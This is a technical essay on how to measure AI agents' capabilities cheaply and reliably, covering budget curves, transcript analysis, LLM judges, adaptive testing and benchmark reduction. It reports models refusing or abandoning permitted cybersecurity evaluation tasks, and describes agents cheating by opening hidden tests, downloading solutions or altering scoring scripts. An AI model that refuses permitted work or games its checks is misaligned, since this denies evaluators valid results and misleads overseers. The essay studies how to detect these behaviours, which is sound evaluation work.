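All of these curves use the beginning of a long run as a substitute for a short run. METR warns that this is correct only if the agent's behaviour doesn't depend on how much budget it expects to have left. A person given a week might spend the first day reading, so stopping them after that day would not show what they could do if they had only one day and started work immediately.

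An agent with 50 million tokens might similarly spend 10 million exploring before it submits anything. The curve would then show no success at 10 million, even if the agent could have solved the task within that budget by working more directly. An agent that knows its budget could always take the same steps as one cut off at that point, so in principle it can do at least as well, but it might rush, skip its checks and do worse. METR says the size of the effect is unknown.

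Evaluators could measure it with fairly few tokens by telling an agent that it has a small budget and comparing the results with the start of its longer runs. Distinguishing a 10% success rate from a 30% one takes about 60 runs of each kind. At 2.5 million tokens per run, the 60 short runs would use at most 150 million tokens, about half of what the ten long runs in the first example used. Evaluators would also need 60 long runs for comparison, but could take those from tests already done for another purpose.

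## Evidence in the record of the run

A curve of success against spending shows when runs succeed, but not why the others fail. An evaluator can find out why by reading the transcripts, which takes time or tokens but no extra runs.

A failed run on the calendar task, for example, could have several causes. If the agent refused to start, the evaluator has learned nothing about its skill. If the container lacked a package that the tests need, the evaluator should fix the container and repeat the run. If the agent had already found the bug when its budget ran out, a larger budget might have been enough. The failure is clear evidence that the agent lacks skill only if it had working tools and budget left and still submitted a wrong fix.

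### Refusals, faults and earned passes

The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* gives the full results of its search for such causes in 6,390 cybersecurity transcripts. Each of the nine models attempted each of the 71 puzzles ten times. The study labels one developer's models A1 to A4 and the other's B1 to B5. An attempt ended when the agent submitted the right answer, used 2.5 million tokens, or filled its context window, the most text the model can take in at once.

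The researchers first read a sample of transcripts from failed runs on ten puzzles and noted anything that looked like a fault. They then wrote programs to count the messages and tool calls in every transcript. Finally, they searched for key phrases and had a language model, GPT-4.1, check the messages in a smaller set of transcripts for statements such as claims that the task was impossible.

Message counts alone revealed the worst fault. About 30% of B4's transcripts were around 800 messages long, and 95% of the model's messages in them were refusals. B4 usually submitted these refusals through the answer tool, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. AISI concluded that B4 had not engaged with the puzzle in at least 30% of its attempts, so its score didn't measure whether it could solve the puzzles.

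Other models tried and then gave up. As their attempts went on, A1, B2 and B3 wrote longer messages and made fewer tool calls. They summarised their progress, asked the user for help or declared the puzzle unsolvable. A different prompt might have kept them working, but the study doesn't show how many more puzzles they would have solved.

The newest model from each developer, A4 and B5, solved 55% of the puzzles at least once in ten attempts. Both scores may be too low. 31% of B5's transcripts contained a warning that it had violated its developer's usage policy, and 10% contained a stock refusal. A4 hardly used its reasoning mode, although the researchers had set it to high. The AI Security Institute's shorter summary attributes the warnings and refusals to two different agents, but the full study attributes both to B5.

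How much refusals lower a score depends on where they occur. Suppose a model would pass each puzzle half the time if it always tried. If it refuses in 30% of runs, its average pass rate falls from 50% to 35%. If the refusals are scattered at random, it will still solve about 99% of the puzzles at least once in ten attempts. If it always refuses the same 30% of puzzles, it will solve only 70% of them. Dropping the refused runs would restore the 50%, but only because the refused puzzles here are no harder than the others. An evaluator who doesn't know whether they are harder should report the pass rate both with and without the refused runs.

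Using a language model to check the messages in 90 failed transcripts cost about £30 per statement. At that rate, checking all 6,390 transcripts for ten statements would cost about £21,000, though successful transcripts are shorter and would cost less. Message counts and phrase searches were far cheaper, so it makes sense to start with them.

Passes need checking too, because a few false ones can multiply an estimated time horizon. AISI looked for transcripts with fewer than two messages from the model, which would have suggested a lucky guess or a broken grader, and found none. This check would miss an agent that spends an hour finding a way to cheat. To catch that, an evaluator can search passing transcripts for signs that the agent opened the hidden tests, downloaded a published solution or changed the scoring script, and then read the matches.

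A search finds only the tricks that the evaluator thought of, so someone should also read a random sample of the passes. If they read 100 and all are genuine, the share of false passes is probably below 3%, provided the reader can recognise a false one.

### Finding where a run was lost

A reader can easily mistake a symptom for a cause. A failing test at step 40 is hard to miss, but the agent may have lost its way at step 6, when it decided which part of the program to change. Shen and colleagues measure this by restarting the agent from successive points in a failed run. They define the "prefix value" as

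V(h_t) = probability that the agent passes if it continues from h_t

where h_t is everything that happened up to step t, and the agent has only its remaining budget. Before the first step, V is the agent's success rate on the task, p. At the end of a failed run it is zero. The loss at step t is

V(h_{t−1}) − V(h_t)

and the losses over the whole run add up to p. The decisive step is the one with the largest loss.

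To estimate V, they repeat the recorded commands in a fresh container and check after each one that the output and changed files match the original run. They save copies of the container along the way. From each copy, they give the model the conversation up to that point and run eight separate continuations, with new random choices in each. Unlike the milestone method, this starts the agent from states it reached itself. Where V falls by at least 25 percentage points between two copies, they test the steps in between, with 32 continuations on each side of the largest fall.

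In one failed run, an agent tried to repair Matplotlib, a plotting library. At step 6 it ran a file search that led it to the wrong part of the code, though nothing visibly failed. The agent passed in 9 of 32 continuations from just before that step and in none of 32 from just after it.

The method needs tasks that the agent sometimes passes, because a run can't lose a chance of success that the agent never had. Shen and colleagues took failed runs only from the 21 of their 150 tasks that the agent passed two to six times out of eight. They also had to discard runs they couldn't reproduce exactly, often because a program printed something different each time, which left 47 runs.

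The decisive step usually came early, a median of 28% of the way through the run. In 35 of the 47 runs, it came at or before the agent's first code change. This suggests that the agent's main weakness on these tasks was diagnosis, which a pass rate could not have shown. But in 30 runs no single step accounted for even half the total loss, so looking for one decisive error would be misleading.

All this took 15,576 continuations, or about 331 for each failed run. That is 13 times the number of original runs (1,200), though a continuation that starts late in a run has less left to do. About 55 of the 331 served only to test the judgments of language models. The procedure is still imprecise. When Shen and colleagues simulated it on their measured curves, it found the exact decisive step 28% of the time and came within three steps 47% of the time. With 32 continuations, an estimated success rate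 of 30% has a standard error of about 8 points, so several small losses are hard to tell apart.

The curves seem to reflect real losses. For 30 of the failed runs, the researchers used the curves to choose when to abandon the run, then restarted the agent from the beginning with the remaining budget. The agent passed 39% of the 240 new runs, compared with an estimated 26% if it had continued from the point where it was stopped.

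An evaluator who only wants an agent's overall success rate would do better to spend the money on new tasks. Running 331 of them once each would give a standard error below 3 percentage points, while 331 continuations are used to explain one failure. Restarts are more useful to a developer who wants to know which part of the agent to improve.

### Correcting an LLM judge

Reading a transcript costs much less than restarting a run, and when there are thousands of transcripts, an LLM judge usually reads them. Shen and colleagues asked four models to mark the first mistake in each of the 47 failed runs and in ten successful ones. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra nearly always agreed. The next-closest pair, GPT-5.5 and o3, gave the same answer on only 21 of the 57 runs.

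When asked three times about the same 20 runs, GPT-6 Astra gave the same answer each time on 19 of them. But it also marked a mistake in eight of the ten successful runs. An agent can make a mistake and recover, so these marks aren't necessarily wrong, but treating them as signs of failure would have wrongly failed most of the successful runs. Asking a judge the same question again reduces random error but doesn't remove a bias like this.

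The researchers measured V before and after 95 steps that the judges had marked, and found no fall at 64 of them. Some of those 64 steps may have caused small losses that 16 continuations on each side were too few to detect reliably. A human reader did only slightly better. The researchers tested ten of the steps that the reader had marked and found no fall at five.

Deciding whether an agent succeeded should be easier than finding its first mistake, but the judge will still make errors. A method called prediction-powered inference corrects for them. The evaluator has the judge score every transcript, has people score a random sample, and calculates

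estimated success rate = mean judge score on all transcripts + mean of (human score − judge score) on the checked sample

The second term estimates the judge's bias and removes it. If there are N transcripts in total and n in the checked sample, the variance of the result is approximately

variance of the judge's scores / N + variance of (human score − judge score) / n

Suppose the judge scores 1,000 transcripts and rates 40% as successful. People check 100 of them, disagree with the judge on about 10%, and find that it overstates the success rate by 5 points. The corrected estimate is 40% − 5% = 35%. The variance of the judge's scores is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, and the variance of the differences is 0.10 − 0.05² = 0.0975. The standard error is therefore

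√(0.24/1,000 + 0.0975/100) = 0.035, or 3.5 points

| Evidence used | Estimated success rate | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 1,000 transcripts | 40% | 1.5 |
| Human checks alone, 100 transcripts | 35% | 4.8 |
| Judge corrected by the 100 checks | 35% | 3.5 |

The judge alone gives the narrowest 95% interval, 37% to 43%, but that interval excludes the corrected estimate. Without the judge, people would have to check about 187 transcripts to reach a standard error of 3.5 points. At ten minutes per transcript, the judge saves them about 14 hours.

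Scoring more transcripts with the judge would add little. Even with an unlimited number, the standard error would be 3.1 points, because the 100 human checks limit how precisely the evaluator can estimate the judge's bias. A poor judge can also make the estimate worse. If the judge disagreed with people on 30% of transcripts, with errors equally common in both directions, the standard error would be 5.7 points, and ignoring the judge would give a better estimate. A refined version of the method gives the judge's scores less weight when they agree poorly with human scores.

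The correction works only if the evaluator chooses the checked transcripts at random. Reviewers often look at suspicious passes first, which is a good way to find cheating, but the judge's error rate on those transcripts is a poor guide to its error rate on the rest. The method also treats the human scores as correct. If the 1,000 transcripts come from repeated runs of a few tasks, the standard error has to account for the repetition, as it would with any pass/fail results.

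### Learning from ordinary work

People who use agents in their jobs produce transcripts every day. An evaluator who can read them doesn't have to build tasks or pay for human baselines and runs. The tasks are also real, with unclear requests and unfamiliar code. But nobody has written a test to show whether the agent succeeded or timed a person doing the same work.

METR (2026) tried this approach in *Analyzing coding agent transcripts to upper bound productivity gains from AI agents*, an exploratory study by Amy Deng published in February. It covers 5,305 transcripts that seven of METR's technical staff produced in January while using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. For each person and day, Deng calculated

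time savings factor = estimated time without AI / time with AI

She measured the time spent with AI by counting the ten-minute periods in which the person typed at least one message. GPT-5 estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the same work, counting the parts that failed as zero.

The factors ranged from about 1.5 to 13. Deng regards them as a soft upper limit on how much faster the staff worked, partly because people do things with an agent that they would otherwise skip. For one staff member, such work made up about 47% of the estimated time in a sample of eight tasks. The judge also tended to count a session as successful when the person closed it without complaining. Several staff members estimated their own time savings, and every estimate was lower than the calculated factor.

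Deng compared the judge's estimates of task length with 34 human estimates. The judge's were usually within a factor of two or three of the human ones, and most often too high. Epoch AI also calls such estimates noisy in its analysis of engineers working on Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The analysis uses the median estimate, sorts the results into broad groups and treats the implied time savings as an upper limit.

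OpenAI uses its researchers' work to estimate success rates for tasks grouped by length. In its November 2026 report, it estimates that success on two-to-four-hour tasks rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Each group spans only a factor of two in length, so if OpenAI's time estimates are about as noisy as METR's, many tasks are in the wrong group.

Success varied greatly with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, 35% in launching them, and 25% in writing code to run models for users. A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), also gives OpenAI's figures of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building environments to train and test models.

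With differences this large, the average can rise without any improvement in the agents. Suppose their success rates stay at 79% on monitoring tasks and 25% on tasks that involve writing code to run models. If monitoring grows from 10% to 40% of the work, the overall success rate rises from 30% to 47%. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of its improvement may come from changes in the tasks that researchers delegate.

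OpenAI's September report gives some evidence of such a change. From January to August, its researchers notably increased their use of agents for technical help and monitoring, the two kinds of work with the highest success rates above. That comparison counts tokens, not tasks of a given length, so it doesn't show how much of the rise from 23% to 46% came from the change. Researchers were also giving agents longer and higher-level tasks, which could hide real improvement. OpenAI could separate these effects by publishing monthly success rates for each kind of work, or by recalculating the average with the same mix of tasks every month.

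A fixed mix would not remove all the selection, because people mostly give agents tasks they expect them to complete. A company could measure the effect by choosing tasks at random from everything its staff plan to do, giving those tasks to an agent whether or not anyone expects it to succeed, and having people check the results. This would give up some of the savings, but far less than building a new benchmark would.

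OpenAI's reported success rates also depend on how it counts successes. Its September figures came from an AI classifier and left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. If 100 tasks included 32 successes and 30 uncertain outcomes, the reported rate would be 32 out of 70, or 46%, but the true rate could be from 32% to 62%. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in that report involved at least one human intervention, so those successes don't show what agents could do alone. The November figures are for work that agents completed on their own, but TechRadar reports that apparently finished work can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct. Outsiders can't check how often this happens, because OpenAI holds the transcripts and does the scoring.

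In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam makes good use of these figures, despite their limits, to estimate that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already allows for impossible requests and faulty tools, which would otherwise count against the agent. He compares these lengths with horizons extrapolated from METR's results using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. The extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

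Part of that gap may come from different definitions of human time. Naam acknowledges that an expert in a particular field might work up to ten times as fast as the generally skilled people whose times METR uses. If the companies' estimates assume such an expert, the gaps shrink to about three and four times, which is still large. The selection of promising tasks also probably makes the companies' figures too high, which strengthens his case.

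Naam's claim that the gap is growing is less certain. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. But the rough 50% horizons calculated earlier from OpenAI's figures doubled about every five months, compared with 3.6 months in METR's latest estimate for its own tasks. Agents may be improving more slowly on real research than on benchmarks, but a change in the kinds of tasks researchers delegate could produce or hide a difference of that size.

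## Choosing which tasks to run, how often, and when to stop

An evaluator with a fixed budget and only pass/fail results can learn more by choosing runs well. Some tasks give far more information per dollar than others, and a comparison may be clear long before the budget is spent.

### Letting each result choose the next task

Computerized adaptive testing uses an item response model to choose each task based on the results so far, as a good oral examiner asks a harder question after a right answer and an easier one after a wrong answer. In the procedure from *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026), the evaluator starts with each task's difficulty b and slope a, estimated from earlier agents' results, and a rough estimate of the new agent's ability. They then run the task with the most Fisher information at that ability estimate, update the estimate, and repeat.

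Agent runs vary so much in price that it makes sense to rank tasks by information per dollar instead. This is a²p(1 − p) divided by the cost of a run, with p calculated at the current ability estimate. In an invented example, suppose the evaluator starts with an ability estimate of 0 and a standard error of 1, and has four tasks to choose from.

| Task | Difficulty | Slope | Cost of a run | Information per $100, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
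|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | $10 | 2.50 | used | used |
| B | 1 | 1 | $10 | 1.97 | 2.29 | used |
| C | 1 | 2 | $50 | 0.84 | 1.42 | 1.95 |
| D | 2 | 1 | $20 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.91 |

After each run, the new estimate is the ability θ at which the starting belief and the results balance:

θ = a₁(x₁ − p₁) + a₂(x₂ − p₂) + …

Here x is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and each p is the chance of passing at the new θ.

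In round 1, the evaluator runs task A and the agent passes. The estimate rises to 0.40 and the standard error falls to 0.90. Task B is now the best value, and the agent passes that too, raising the estimate to 0.84 and lowering the standard error to 0.83. In round 3, the evaluator pays $50 for task C because its steep slope makes up for the price. The agent fails, the estimate drops to 0.48, and the standard error falls to 0.67.

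These three runs cost $70. If the evaluator wants to stop at a standard error of 0.3, the total information must reach 1/0.3², or 11.1. It is now 2.2, including 1 from the starting belief. The evaluator would need about 36 more runs, even if each is a $10 task with a slope of 1 that the agent has an even chance of passing.

Hofmann and colleagues' adaptive method ignores price because they built it for ordinary questions, which cost roughly the same to ask. They tested it on copies of six language models saved at different points in training. In one test, they used a model's rank on one benchmark to predict its rank on another that tests the same ability. With ten questions per benchmark, the prediction was off by an average of 20.0 places when the questions were chosen randomly and 10.1 when they were chosen adaptively. With 500 questions, the errors were 9.1 places for random selection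 and 8.3 for adaptive. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, the adaptive method gave better predictions and steadier scores than random selection while using one-fiftieth as many questions.

Most of the improvement in prediction came from replacing the plain percentage correct with an ability estimate. Choosing questions adaptively mainly reduced the noise between one saved copy of the model and the next. When Hofmann and colleagues stopped each test once the standard error fell to a preset level, one model needed about 20 questions early in training and over 80 midway through.

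This loop works less well for long agent tasks, because each choice has to wait for the previous result. Doing 40 eight-hour runs one after another takes 13 days. Choosing five tasks at a time and running them in parallel cuts that to under three days, but makes the choices slightly worse. The evaluator also needs to reserve some of the budget for long tasks, since the loop would otherwise keep picking cheap short ones.

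### How many times to run each task

The best number of repeats depends on how much a new task costs compared with another run of an old one. Suppose each task costs C_T to build and each run costs C_R. With n tasks and K runs of each, the total cost is

B = n(C_T + K·C_R)

Write V_b for the between-task variance and V_w for the within-task variance. The variance of the average success rate is then (V_b + V_w/K)/n. Replacing n with B/(C_T + K·C_R) gives

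variance = (V_b + V_w/K)(C_T + K·C_R) / B

Multiplying out the brackets leaves two terms that depend on K. One is K·V_b·C_R, which grows with more repeats, and the other is V_w·C_T/K, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest where the two are equal, so the best number of repeats is

K* = √[(C_T / C_R) × (V_w / V_b)]

If a task costs $5,000 to build, a run costs $50, the within-task variance is 0.08 and the between-task variance is 0.16, then the best number of runs per task, K*, is √(100 × 0.5), or about 7. Because the formula doesn't include the budget, an evaluator with more money should build more tasks and still run each about seven times.

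| Runs per task | Tasks that $100,000 pays for | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.8 | 11.0 |
| 3 | 19.4 | 9.8 |
| 7 | 18.7 | 9.6 |
| 20 | 16.7 | 9.9 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 12.7 |

Three to 20 runs per task work almost as well as seven, so the evaluator needs only rough values for the variances. Running a small pilot set of tasks twice each is enough to get them. Two runs of a task with success rate p give different results with probability 2p(1 − p), so the within-task variance is about half the share of tasks whose two results differ. If 16% differ, it is about 0.08. Subtracting that from m(1 − m), where m is the average success rate, leaves the between-task variance.

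The best number of runs per task, K*, is smaller when the cost of building a task is spread over many agents. If 50 agents will attempt the same $5,000 task, each agent's share is $100 and K* falls to 1. With these variances, METR's usual six runs per task would be best if a task cost about 72 times as much as a run.

When the tasks already exist, C_T is zero, so the evaluator should run every task once before running any task twice.

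### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

If agents A and B attempt the same n tasks once each, the variance of the difference between their success rates is

(V_A + V_B − 2r√(V_A·V_B)) / n

where V_A and V_B are the variances of a single outcome for each agent and r is the correlation between their outcomes on the same task. The higher r is, the more pairing helps. With separate sets of tasks, r is zero.

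Suppose agents A and B run the same 100 tasks. Both pass on 45, both fail on 35, only A passes on 14, and only B passes on 6, so A leads by 59% to 51%. The correlation between their results is about 0.61, and the standard error of the 8-point lead is 4.4 points. If each agent ran a separate set of 100 tasks, the standard error would be 7.0 points, and each would need about 254 tasks to bring it down to 4.4.

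The 80 tasks on which the agents agree don't help show which is better, so the comparison depends on the other 20. If the agents were equally good, each would have an even chance of winning any of those 20, and a split at least as uneven as 14 to 6 would happen about 12% of the time. A's lead could therefore easily be luck. This calculation is called McNemar's exact test.

### Stopping early

Suppose the evaluator had checked those results after every 20 tasks. After 40 tasks, A had won nine of the disagreements and B one. If the agents were equal, a split at least this uneven would occur only 2.1% of the time, so an evaluator using the usual 5% threshold would have stopped and declared A better, with a lead of 20 points. On the remaining 60 tasks, each agent won five disagreements.

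Each extra look at the results adds another chance of a false alarm. If two agents are equally capable and the threshold is 5%, five equally spaced looks produce a false alarm about 14% of the time, and ten looks about 19%. To keep the overall rate at 5% with five looks, the evaluator can require a probability below about 1.6% at each look. Under that stricter threshold, the test would have continued after the 2.1% result.

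Medical trials often use a scheme whose threshold starts high and falls as data accumulate. With five looks, the O'Brien–Fleming version requires a lead of about 4.6 standard errors at the first look, 3.2 at the second and 2.04 at the last. A single test at the end would require 1.96, so an evaluator who never stops early needs only a slightly larger lead. These thresholds assume a large sample, a number of looks fixed in advance and tasks run in random order.

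Stopping once the standard error reaches a target is less risky because the rule doesn't depend directly on which agent is ahead. Stopping when the remaining tasks can't reverse the lead is safe if the only question is which agent would score higher on that benchmark.

*How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (Huang, 2026) examined how early evaluators could stop on real agent benchmarks. It replayed completed public results in many random orders and checked whether part of a benchmark supported the same conclusion as all of it. Each comparison tested whether one agent beat another by more than a chosen margin, and the result could be yes, no or unresolved.

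Running a share of the tasks counted as enough if at most 5% of conclusions were wrong in either direction and at most 25% of comparisons stayed unresolved. The completed tasks also had to cover every group, such as each software project, roughly in proportion to its size.

| Benchmark | Share of tasks needed to detect any lead | A lead above 5 points | A lead above 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld (operating apps through code) | 15% | 15% | 15% |
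| tau-bench (customer service) | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| SWE-bench Lite (software repair) | not enough at 95% | 55% | 35% |

On SWE-bench Verified, running a quarter of the tasks was enough to keep errors within the limit, but only because the rule left 94% of comparisons unresolved. Reporting the error rate alone would make this partial test look excellent.

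The coverage requirement probably explains some of the high figures. When Huang allowed one fewer task per software project, 75% of SWE-bench Lite was enough to detect any lead. Giving more runs to the projects where the difference between two agents' results varied most also helped, but that version used the completed results to find those projects. During a test, an evaluator would have to estimate which projects these are from a pilot or from older agents.

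Running the cheapest tasks first failed badly. On tau-bench, the cheapest quarter of the tasks cost 11.5% of the full price, but it never covered the benchmark's three domains in the required proportions. It missed four of the five real leads above 5 points, including both above 10. The exact counts mean little because they come from only four agents, but the cause, that cheap tasks tend to be alike, would apply elsewhere.

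Huang's percentages are not a stopping rule, because each replay fixes the share of tasks in advance and doesn't account for checking the results repeatedly. Each replay also compares part of a benchmark with the whole of the same benchmark, so it gives no evidence about how the agents would do on other tasks.

### How small a benchmark can be

Researchers first tried to shrink benchmarks of ordinary questions. *tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) replaced MMLU's 14,000 questions with 100 chosen ones and reported estimates that were off by less than 2% on average. For a model that answers 70% correctly, an estimate from 100 random questions would be off by about 3.7 points on average, and it would take over 300 questions to get the error down to 2 points.

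The choice of questions may have contributed little to that gain. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, with 50 questions per model. One simple method takes 50 random questions and uses older models' results to learn how scores on those 50 relate to scores on the full test. It cut the average error by 37% compared with averaging the 50 results. The best method from *tinyBenchmarks* cut it by 30%. Trying 10,000 random sets and keeping the most promising one increased the reduction only from 37% to 42%.

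Agent benchmarks have fewer tasks to spare. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) proposes running only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents passed. On benchmarks with enough such tasks, this removed 44% to 70% of the total. Ndzomga tested several ways of choosing tasks, using agents that had played no part in the choice, including agents with unfamiliar scaffolds and agents released later. The best method in each test gave a rank correlation of 0.90 to 0.96 with the full benchmark. In the worst case, a reduced benchmark put about 90% of pairs of agents in the same order as the full benchmark did.

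Predictions of the scores were much less reliable than predictions of the ranking. The share of variation in scores they explained (R²) was 0.90 at best, but fell to 0.65 for unfamiliar scaffolds and 0.54 when Ndzomga set aside a random fifth of the agents. A ranking may be enough for someone choosing between two products, but not for a safety policy that sets a limit on an agent's success rate.

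*Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, 2026) looked at the success rate directly, comparing ways of choosing a fifth of the tasks on ten agent benchmarks. The table gives the median results for 13 agents on SWE-bench Verified, where running all 500 tasks cost about $225.

| How they chose 100 tasks | Error in success rate (points) | Failures found | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
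| At random | 3.3 | 27.4 | $45 |
| One from each category in turn | 1.8 | 29.0 | $47 |
| Tasks that about half of other agents passed | 12.6 | 39.8 | $63 |
| Tasks that a language model judged hardest | 25.8 | 53.0 | $80 |

The category method groups tasks by features such as the software project, the length of the description and whether it includes an error message. It then takes the longest task from each group and repeats this until it has enough tasks. For one agent, GPT 5.2 Codex, it cut the cost from $225 to $47 with an error of 0.8 points. But 100 random tasks would have been just as cheap, so the saving comes from running fewer tasks, and any benefit from the selection is in the smaller error.

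That benefit is hard to estimate, because the method always picks the same tasks and may have done well by chance. When Asgari and colleagues used it to choose half of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, its error rose to 2.8 points, while the error of random selection fell to 1.6. On USACO, a competitive programming benchmark, its error with a fifth of the tasks was 13.8 points, compared with 4.2 for random selection.

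The method's results are also likely to be biased, because it underrepresents the largest categories. It divides SWE-bench Verified into 89 categories, and the five largest contain 35% of the tasks. But a selection of 100 tasks that takes one from each category in turn can include at most ten from those five. Weighting each category's result by its share of the benchmark would correct this.

Over all ten benchmarks, the category method still had the best average rank for estimating success rates, and its advantage over random selection was statistically significant. But the significance test treated 298 agents' results as independent, even though agents on the same benchmark faced the same selected tasks and 101 of the results came from one benchmark. The evidence is therefore closer to ten independent comparisons than to 298.

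### Finding informative tasks in advance

Ndzomga's rule of keeping tasks with middling pass rates follows from the formula for Fisher information. If all slopes are equal, the information in a run, as a share of the maximum, is

informativeness = 4p(1 − p)

Tasks at the edges of Ndzomga's range, with pass rates of 30% and 70%, still score 0.84.

Wang, Tong and colleagues (2026) use this formula in *Self-Evolving Evaluation Environments for Computer-Use Agents* to check whether a benchmark stays informative as agents improve. Their system makes desktop tasks, such as editing a spreadsheet, harder over four rounds of rewriting. Informativeness, on a scale of 0 to 100, rose by 20.8 points to 69.7.

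Their p, however, is the average graded score of five agents, not a pass rate. If all five agents score 0.5 on a task, its informativeness is 100 even though the task doesn't separate them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the figure measures potential information and not the spread between agents. By the last round, the agents fully passed only 13% to 19% of the tasks, so pass/fail results could not have had an average informativeness above about 55.

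An average over several agents can also mislead an evaluator who is testing just one. If weak agents always fail a task and strong ones always pass it, p may be 0.5 overall, but the evaluator would learn almost nothing from another run by the strongest agent. Wang and colleagues use a separate procedure for individual agents. After a clear pass, their system writes a harder version of the task by raising one demand, such as the number of items to change. After a clear fail, it writes an easier version. If the run hit its step limit or something else interfered, the system first tries to remove the obstacle.

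This allows adaptive testing to continue when the existing tasks run out. But each new task needs its own scoring script, and those scripts agreed with human judgments on only 84% of 400 runs. An error in a script could look like a change in the agent's ability.

#### Guessing difficulty from the description

A new task has no past pass rates, so Asgari and colleagues tried to predict its difficulty before any agent ran it. One method scores features of the task's text. For example, a long description raises the predicted difficulty, while naming the faulty file lowers it because the bug is easier to locate. In another method, a language model rates several aspects of the task from 1 to 4, such as how hard the bug is to find and how much code has to change.

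The language model's ratings were usually better for finding failures. On SWE-bench Verified, the 100 tasks with the highest combined ratings exposed 53 failures, compared with 34 for the text features and 27.4 for random selection. On GAIA, the text features did no better than random selection. Rating every task in all ten benchmarks cost about $45.50 with Claude Sonnet 5, and the ratings can be reused for any number of agents.

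Running only the hardest tasks naturally makes an agent look worse than it is, but the evaluator can correct for this. Suppose a language model rates 100 of 500 tasks as hard. The agent would pass half of those and 80% of the other 400, so its true success rate is 74%. If the evaluator runs 50 random tasks from each group, the plain average will be about 65%. Weighting the groups by size gives

0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 80% = 74%

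The standard error is 4.7 points, slightly larger than the 4.4 from 100 tasks chosen at random from the whole benchmark. In return, the evaluator can expect about 35 failures to study instead of 26. The ratings don't have to be accurate for the weighted average to be right, because the evaluator chooses at random within each group. If the ratings were poor, the evaluator would only find fewer extra failures.

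### When the new agent is unlike the old ones

Most of these savings depend on difficulties, slopes and historical pass rates from older agents, but evaluators most want to measure agents that can do something the older ones couldn't.

Zhang and colleagues tested this by using weaker models to predict the scores of stronger ones. In this test, most of the methods were no more accurate than simply averaging the scores on a random sample of questions. The one method that remained more accurate predicts the new model's result on every question, then corrects for the errors found on the questions the model answered, much like using human checks to correct an LLM judge. Its advantage shrank as the new models outperformed the old ones by more.

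Adaptive testing has a weakness at the top of the difficulty scale. Hofmann and colleagues point out that the questions no earlier model answered correctly all get effectively the same maximum difficulty. A stronger model will quickly reach those questions, and the test can't distinguish the hard ones from the nearly impossible ones.

A subset chosen from tasks of medium difficulty can miss new capabilities entirely. For example, a hypothetical benchmark might have 40 tasks that older agents nearly always passed, 30 that they passed about half the time, and 30 that they almost never passed.

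| | 40 easy tasks | 30 middling tasks | 30 hard tasks | Whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 98% | 80% | 10% | 66% |
| Agent B | 98% | 75% | 40% | 74% |

An evaluator who ran only the tasks of medium difficulty would rank A first, with 80%. But B is better overall, and a safety evaluator would most want to know about its success on the hard tasks. Ndzomga's high rank correlations suggest that such reversals have been uncommon so far, but they are calculated across whole populations of agents and could easily stay high even if one unusual new agent were misranked.

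More runs won't reveal that the old difficulties are wrong, because the standard error is calculated as if they were right. Suppose a developer has trained its agent heavily on one kind of task, so that tasks labelled difficulty 2 are only as hard as difficulty 1 for that agent. If its real ability is 1, it will pass half of them, and the adaptive test's estimate of its ability will settle at 2 while the standard error shrinks.

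Evaluators can catch large errors of this kind by using part of the budget for tasks chosen at random from the whole benchmark. If the model predicts a 70% pass rate on 30 such tasks and the agent passes 15, the gap is about 2.4 standard errors, and the evaluator should stop relying on the old difficulties. The random tasks also give an estimate of the success rate that doesn't depend on earlier agents, although with 30 tasks its standard error is about 9 percentage points. Ndzomga recommends returning to the full benchmark from time to time and after any major jump in capability.
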